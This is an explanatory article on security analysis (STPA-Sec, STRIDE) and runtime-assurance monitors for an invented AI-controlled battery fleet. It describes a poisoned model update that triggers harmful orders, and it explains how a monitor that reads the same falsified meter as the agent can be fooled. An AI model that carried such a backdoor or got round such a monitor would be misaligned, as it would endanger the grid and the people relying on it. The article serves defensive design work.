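System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how a system could cause harm, even if all its parts work as designed. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) adapted it for security as STPA-Sec. STPA-Sec starts with the losses an owner can't accept and works back to the conditions that would allow them, whereas many security analyses start with attackers and their methods. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) divides STPA into four steps, which STPA-Sec largely shares.

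**Step 1: losses and hazards.** The battery company wants to prevent injuries, power cuts, damaged equipment and financial losses. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint that the design must enforce.

| Hazard | Possible loss | Constraint |
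|---|---|---|
| The fleet's power changes faster than the island's generators can follow | Power cut | Change by at most 2.5 MW in each four-second step |
| The fleet pushes the frequency further from 50 Hz | Power cut | Don't discharge above 50.1 Hz or charge below 49.9 Hz |
| The fleet overloads the line out of town | Damage, power cut | Send out at most 20 MW |
| A battery overheats or overcharges | Fire, injury | Each battery stops itself, whatever its orders |
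| The batteries are empty when the grid needs them | Power cut, financial loss | Keep at least a fifth of the charge in reserve |

**Step 2: the control diagram.** The analysts draw every controller, the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. For the fleet, the diagram contains four control relationships:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Agent | New versions | Test results |
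| Staff | Agent and batteries | Overrides, settings, shutdown | Website display |
| Agent | Batteries | Power target every four seconds | Charge, temperature and power |
| Battery controller | Cells and inverter | Charge, discharge or stop | Its own sensors |

The price feed and the frequency meter also supply data to the agent, and both are trust boundaries.

**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways. Applied to the agent's power targets, they are:

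- **Missing:** the frequency is falling, but the agent sends no new target and the batteries keep charging.
- **Harmful:** the agent orders the batteries to discharge when the frequency is already too high.
- **Badly timed:** an order to discharge arrives after generators have corrected a shortage, and causes a surplus.
- **Wrong duration:** the batteries keep discharging until they are empty.

In step 4, the analysts identify loss scenarios, which describe what could lead to each unsafe command. Often the controller has a false picture of the situation. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. As its legs unfolded, the sensors produced signals that the software interpreted as a landing, so it shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors behaved as expected, but the software's requirements did not include this behaviour.

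An attacker can give the agent false information. Suppose the batteries receive an order to discharge when the grid frequency is already too high. A false price could have misled the agent, someone with a stolen password could have sent the order, or a corrupted update could have changed how the agent decides. A rule that blocks such orders works in all three cases, even if nobody knows the cause.

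### What a list of threats finds and misses

STRIDE, a common alternative, lists threats to each component under six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For the price feed, analysts would ask whether someone could impersonate the market, change a price or block the messages.

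*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues, 2022) applies both methods to a model of a ship. Using STPA-Sec, the researchers found 17 ways a command to start a ballast pump could be unsafe. Some occurred because an attacker had taken over the engine controller, but the method didn't show how. STRIDE was good at listing cyber threats but didn't cover physical safety. The researchers recommend using STRIDE's results as input to STPA-Sec. Neither method covers how easy an attack is or how skilled the attacker must be, so the battery company has to assess both itself.

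A shorter list of threats can be more useful than a longer one. In an industrial case study, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a team using STRIDE listed 27 threats, but 15 lacked an attack scenario or a specific vulnerability. A team using a risk-focused variant listed 13, of which eight were high-priority, compared with four of the first team's. Because the study compared only two teams, the difference could partly reflect who was on them.

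Leveson and Thomas report that, in all the comparisons they know of, STPA found every accident scenario that older safety methods found, plus many more. They developed and teach the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. One of their examples shows why interactions matter. A rental company in Washington State had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The device disabled cars on moving ferries, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks could remove them. A list of threats to the device might have covered theft without identifying this problem.

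The battery company would find data poisoning listed in catalogues of known attacks on AI, such as MITRE ATLAS. But ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that existing catalogues focus on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. They recommend STPA-Sec because many risks come from interactions between components. For the battery fleet, the best approach is to use STPA-Sec to decide which commands must never take effect, then STRIDE and the catalogues to find how an attacker could trigger them.

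### A false price feed

At midday the sun is shining, electricity is cheap and the fleet is charging at 25 MW. The frequency is slightly high, at 50.12 Hz. An attacker sends a false, very high price, and the agent orders the batteries to discharge at full power. Switching from charging to discharging adds 50 MW to the island's surplus and sends 25 MW down a line built for 20 MW.

The company can require the market operator to sign its prices. Because a signed price can still be false, the company can also compare each price with a second source and accept changes only every five minutes, when the market sets a new price. The rule against discharging above 50.1 Hz is the most direct defence because it works even if every price check fails.

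A believable false price can still cost money when the frequency is normal. Selling at 25 MW for five minutes delivers about 2.1 megawatt-hours, so a price error of €100 per megawatt-hour costs roughly €208. Without the reserve rule, a longer attack can empty full batteries in two hours, just before the evening peak. The rule would stop the sale with a fifth of the charge left.

### A stolen operator credential

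An attacker with a staff member's password could control the batteries directly, without misleading the agent. In the commercial system that Liew and colleagues studied, anyone with a valid login could change the charging limits and override the batteries' settings. If the invented company's website worked this way, the attacker could remove a limit and then order the fleet to exceed it.

The step limit therefore belongs in the batteries' own software, and the website should have no command to change it. Changing it would require a software update signed with a key that the company keeps offline. To override the whole fleet, a staff member would need a colleague's approval and a credential that expires after ten minutes. Each battery should also reject old messages, because an attacker could record a valid order and send it again. A STRIDE tool flagged this risk in the commercial system.

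Cancelling the stolen credential may not end the attack, because the attacker's last order could stay in force. Liew and colleagues found that the inverter's controller kept using its last settings if new ones didn't arrive. In the invented fleet, every order expires after 12 seconds, or three missed steps, and the battery then follows a simple local rule.

### A corrupted model update

An attacker who poisons the training data could make the next version of the agent issue harmful orders in response to a particular price. The developers would then test and sign the corrupted version without noticing anything wrong.

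The company can first run a new version without carrying out its orders, then let it control 50 batteries (0.25 MW), then 500, and finally all 5,000. But as with staged updates to robotaxis, the trigger may not appear until the new version controls the whole fleet. The company must therefore also prevent the update from changing the step limit or the software that checks the agent's orders.

If the new version misbehaves, the company can return to the previous one. It also has to find and remove the poisoned data, or the next version may learn the same behaviour.

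| | False price feed | Stolen credential | Corrupted update |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry point** | Market data | Staff website | Training data or update file |
| **Attacker's needs** | Control of the feed or a way to forge it | A password and any second login step | Access to the developers' systems |
| **Effect** | The agent buys or sells at the wrong time | The attacker controls the batteries | The agent misbehaves when triggered |
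| **Time to harm** | 4 seconds for a full swing, or 80 with the step limit | The same | The same after the trigger, which may take months to appear |
| **Prevention** | Signature, second source, frequency rule | Short-lived credentials, second approval, limits in the batteries | Controlled training data, staged release, separately protected limits |
| **Detection** | Prices disagree | Orders that the agent didn't propose | Unusual orders from normal data |
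| **Recovery** | Ignore the feed and use the local rule | Cancel access and let orders expire | Restore the old version and clean the data |

The threat model leaves out an attacker who steals the offline key for the batteries' software. That attacker could remove every limit at once, so the company should treat the key as its most valuable secret.

### What the step limit buys

The fleet's limit of 2.5 MW per step works out to 0.5 kW per battery. If every battery stays within its own limit, the fleet can't exceed its limit, so no battery needs data about the others. The full 50 MW swing then takes 20 steps (80 seconds) instead of one step.

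The table shows how far the fleet could move before an automatic system or a person stopped it.

| Time until the attack stops | Change without the limit | Change with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 50 MW | 2.5 MW |
| 20 seconds | 50 MW | 12.5 MW |
| 40 seconds | 50 MW | 25 MW |
| 80 seconds | 50 MW | 50 MW |

The step limit also weakens attacks that repeatedly reverse the fleet. Myrén and colleagues describe an attacker who increases demand, waits for the grid's reserves to add supply, and then adds supply as well. If the attacker reverses the fleet every 20 seconds, the limit reduces each swing from 50 MW to 12.5 MW.

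But the limit only slows the attack. After 80 seconds the fleet can still be 50 MW away from its correct power level, and a small grid might not cope with that. The company also needs a way to stop the agent during those 80 seconds.

### Runtime assurance and when to switch

Runtime assurance could stop the agent in time. Its best-known form is the Simplex design, which has three parts:

- **An untrusted controller** does the normal work. Here it is the learning agent.
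- **A monitor** checks whether the agent's orders could lead to danger. Here it runs on a separate computer at the town's substation, with its own frequency and line meters.
- **A simple safe controller** takes over if necessary. Here it is a fixed rule in each battery that gradually reduces power to zero, unless the battery's own frequency reading shows that the grid needs help.

The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent the danger. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, state the condition precisely. The monitor must switch if the proposed action could:

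1. make the system unsafe during the next control period, or
2. leave it, at the end of that period, in a state from which the safe controller couldn't keep it safe.

This condition keeps the system safe if it starts in a recoverable state and the monitor's information and model of the system are correct.

For the line out of town, let *p* be the measured power in MW, *r* the largest change per step and *d* the number of steps between the measurement and the safe controller taking effect. The monitor must switch before

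*p* + *dr* > 20

If the reading may be one step old and the handover takes another step, *d* = 2. With *r* = 2.5, the fleet could add 5 MW before the safe controller takes effect, so the monitor must switch before the line carries more than 15 MW. Without the step limit, an attacker who sent orders directly to the batteries could raise the fleet's output to 25 MW in one step from any starting point, so no threshold would be early enough.

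With this margin, the agent can use only 15 of the line's 20 MW. A limit of 1 MW per step would let it use 18 MW, but a full swing would then take 200 seconds. Faster meters would be a better investment because they reduce *d* without slowing the fleet.

The monitor doesn't always have to take full control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also describes filters that change an order just enough to make it safe. The step limit works similarly, so if the agent requests an increase of 10 MW, the batteries deliver 2.5 MW of it in the first step.

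### Evidence that it works

The Boeing 777 already uses a related design. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it has a complex flight controller and a second one, based on the simpler control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. This is good evidence that two controllers can work together in service, but it doesn't show how well the arrangement resists an attacker.

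Damare and colleagues used an industry-standard simulator to test Simplex against deliberate attacks on a microgrid, a small local grid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network controlled the solar inverter's voltage, with a conventional controller as backup. An attack program started from 100,000 states in each of three set-ups and found 19 cases that made the neural network break the voltage limit. With Simplex switched on, the voltage stayed within the limit in all 19 cases.

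In a separate test with a controller that kept raising the voltage, the monitor switched about three steps, or nine milliseconds, before the limit. It never switched during normal operation, so the microgrid kept the neural network's faster response. In one set-up, the network reached the right voltage in 67.5 milliseconds, compared with 102.3 for the conventional controller.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) used checks during operation instead of proving mathematically in advance that the safe controller was safe. Their design prevented collisions in case studies of robots and groups of F-16 aircraft, although the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. This could help the battery company if its backup controller became too complicated to prove safe.

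### Where it fails

A monitor that relies on the same data as the agent can make the same mistakes. If both read the same frequency meter and an attacker makes it show 49.8 Hz, the agent orders a discharge and the monitor approves it. A second meter helps only if the attacker can't falsify both. The batteries' inverters provide a better check because each can measure the frequency itself. If the monitor uses the median of 5,000 readings, an attacker has to falsify about half of them. But if all the readings pass through one cloud server, an attacker who takes over that server can falsify them all. Each battery should therefore check its own frequency reading before it carries out an order.

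Damare and colleagues leave noise and other uncertainty to future work, so their proof doesn't cover false readings either.

A state that is safe for one battery can be dangerous for the fleet, as with robotaxis that all stop at once. If 5,000 batteries are discharging at full power and the monitor disconnects them, the island instantly loses 25 MW. An attacker could trigger the monitor to cause this. The step limit therefore has to apply to the safe controller too, which makes a full stop take 40 seconds. The batteries should also return to the agent's control gradually, so an attacker can't switch the fleet rapidly between controllers.

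The step limit conflicts with fire safety because an overheating battery has to stop at once, and the limit would make it wait. The company can safely make an exception for a few batteries but not for 5,000 that report overheating in the same second. Each battery should use a temperature sensor that nobody can change over the network, so an attacker can't trigger the exception remotely.

Limits can also make a system less useful. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how a monitor that switches too cautiously reduces efficiency for the sake of safety. In Sweden, providers of the fastest frequency reserve must respond within 0.7 to 1.3 seconds. The invented fleet could supply at most 2.5 MW in that time, a tenth of its capacity. The company could stop offering this reserve or let batteries respond faster when their own meters show a sudden frequency drop.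 The exception must not apply to commands sent over the network, or an attacker would use it.

Adding batteries can weaken the limit without anyone noticing. If the company adds another 5,000 batteries with the same settings, the fleet can change by 5 MW per step, and the monitor would then have to switch at 10 MW instead of 15. The company therefore needs to review the limits whenever it adds batteries.

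### How to test the design

The company could connect ten real batteries to a simulator that represents the other 4,990 and the island's grid. Testers would then try the three attacks with one defence switched off at a time. The frequency rule should still block a dangerous order when the price checks are off, and the batteries should still obey the step limit when the monitor is off. Testers should also send an excessive order with a valid signature, because a battery that accepts it is relying on the sender to issue only safe orders.

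Each test should measure the handover delay assumed in the switching condition. If the handover takes effect 12 seconds after the reading instead of 8, *d* is 3 and the threshold has to fall from 15 to 12.5 MW. The safe controller needs its own tests, including one in which the whole fleet loses its connection at full power.

Random tests of the agent are unlikely to find rare weaknesses. In one of Damare and colleagues' setups, even a program designed to find attacks succeeded from only eight of 100,000 starting states. At that rate, a tester who tried 1,000 states would have about a 92% chance of finding nothing. The company should put more of its effort into testing the monitor and the limits, which are simple enough to check thoroughly.

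### What to log

For every four-second step, the company should record:

- the prices and frequency readings, with their sources and times
- the agent's version and the order it proposed
- the monitor's decision and how close the fleet was to a limit
- the order the batteries received, who or what sent it, and how they responded

It should also log every login, update and change of settings. The agent shouldn't be able to write to these logs, and the staff website shouldn't be able to delete them, since an attacker may have a staff password. The batteries, the monitor and the cloud service need synchronised clocks, or investigators won't know which event came first.

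The fleet would produce 21,600 decisions and 108 million battery reports a day. At 100 bytes each, the reports would take up about 11 gigabytes a day. The company could keep the decisions for years and delete the battery reports after a few weeks, except those recorded around the time of an alarm.

These records would help investigators tell the three attacks apart. If the attacker falsified the price, the recorded price differs from the market's own records. If the attacker stole credentials, the batteries received orders that the agent never proposed. If the attacker corrupted an update, the data and the sender look normal, but the previous version of the agent gives a different order when run on the same data.
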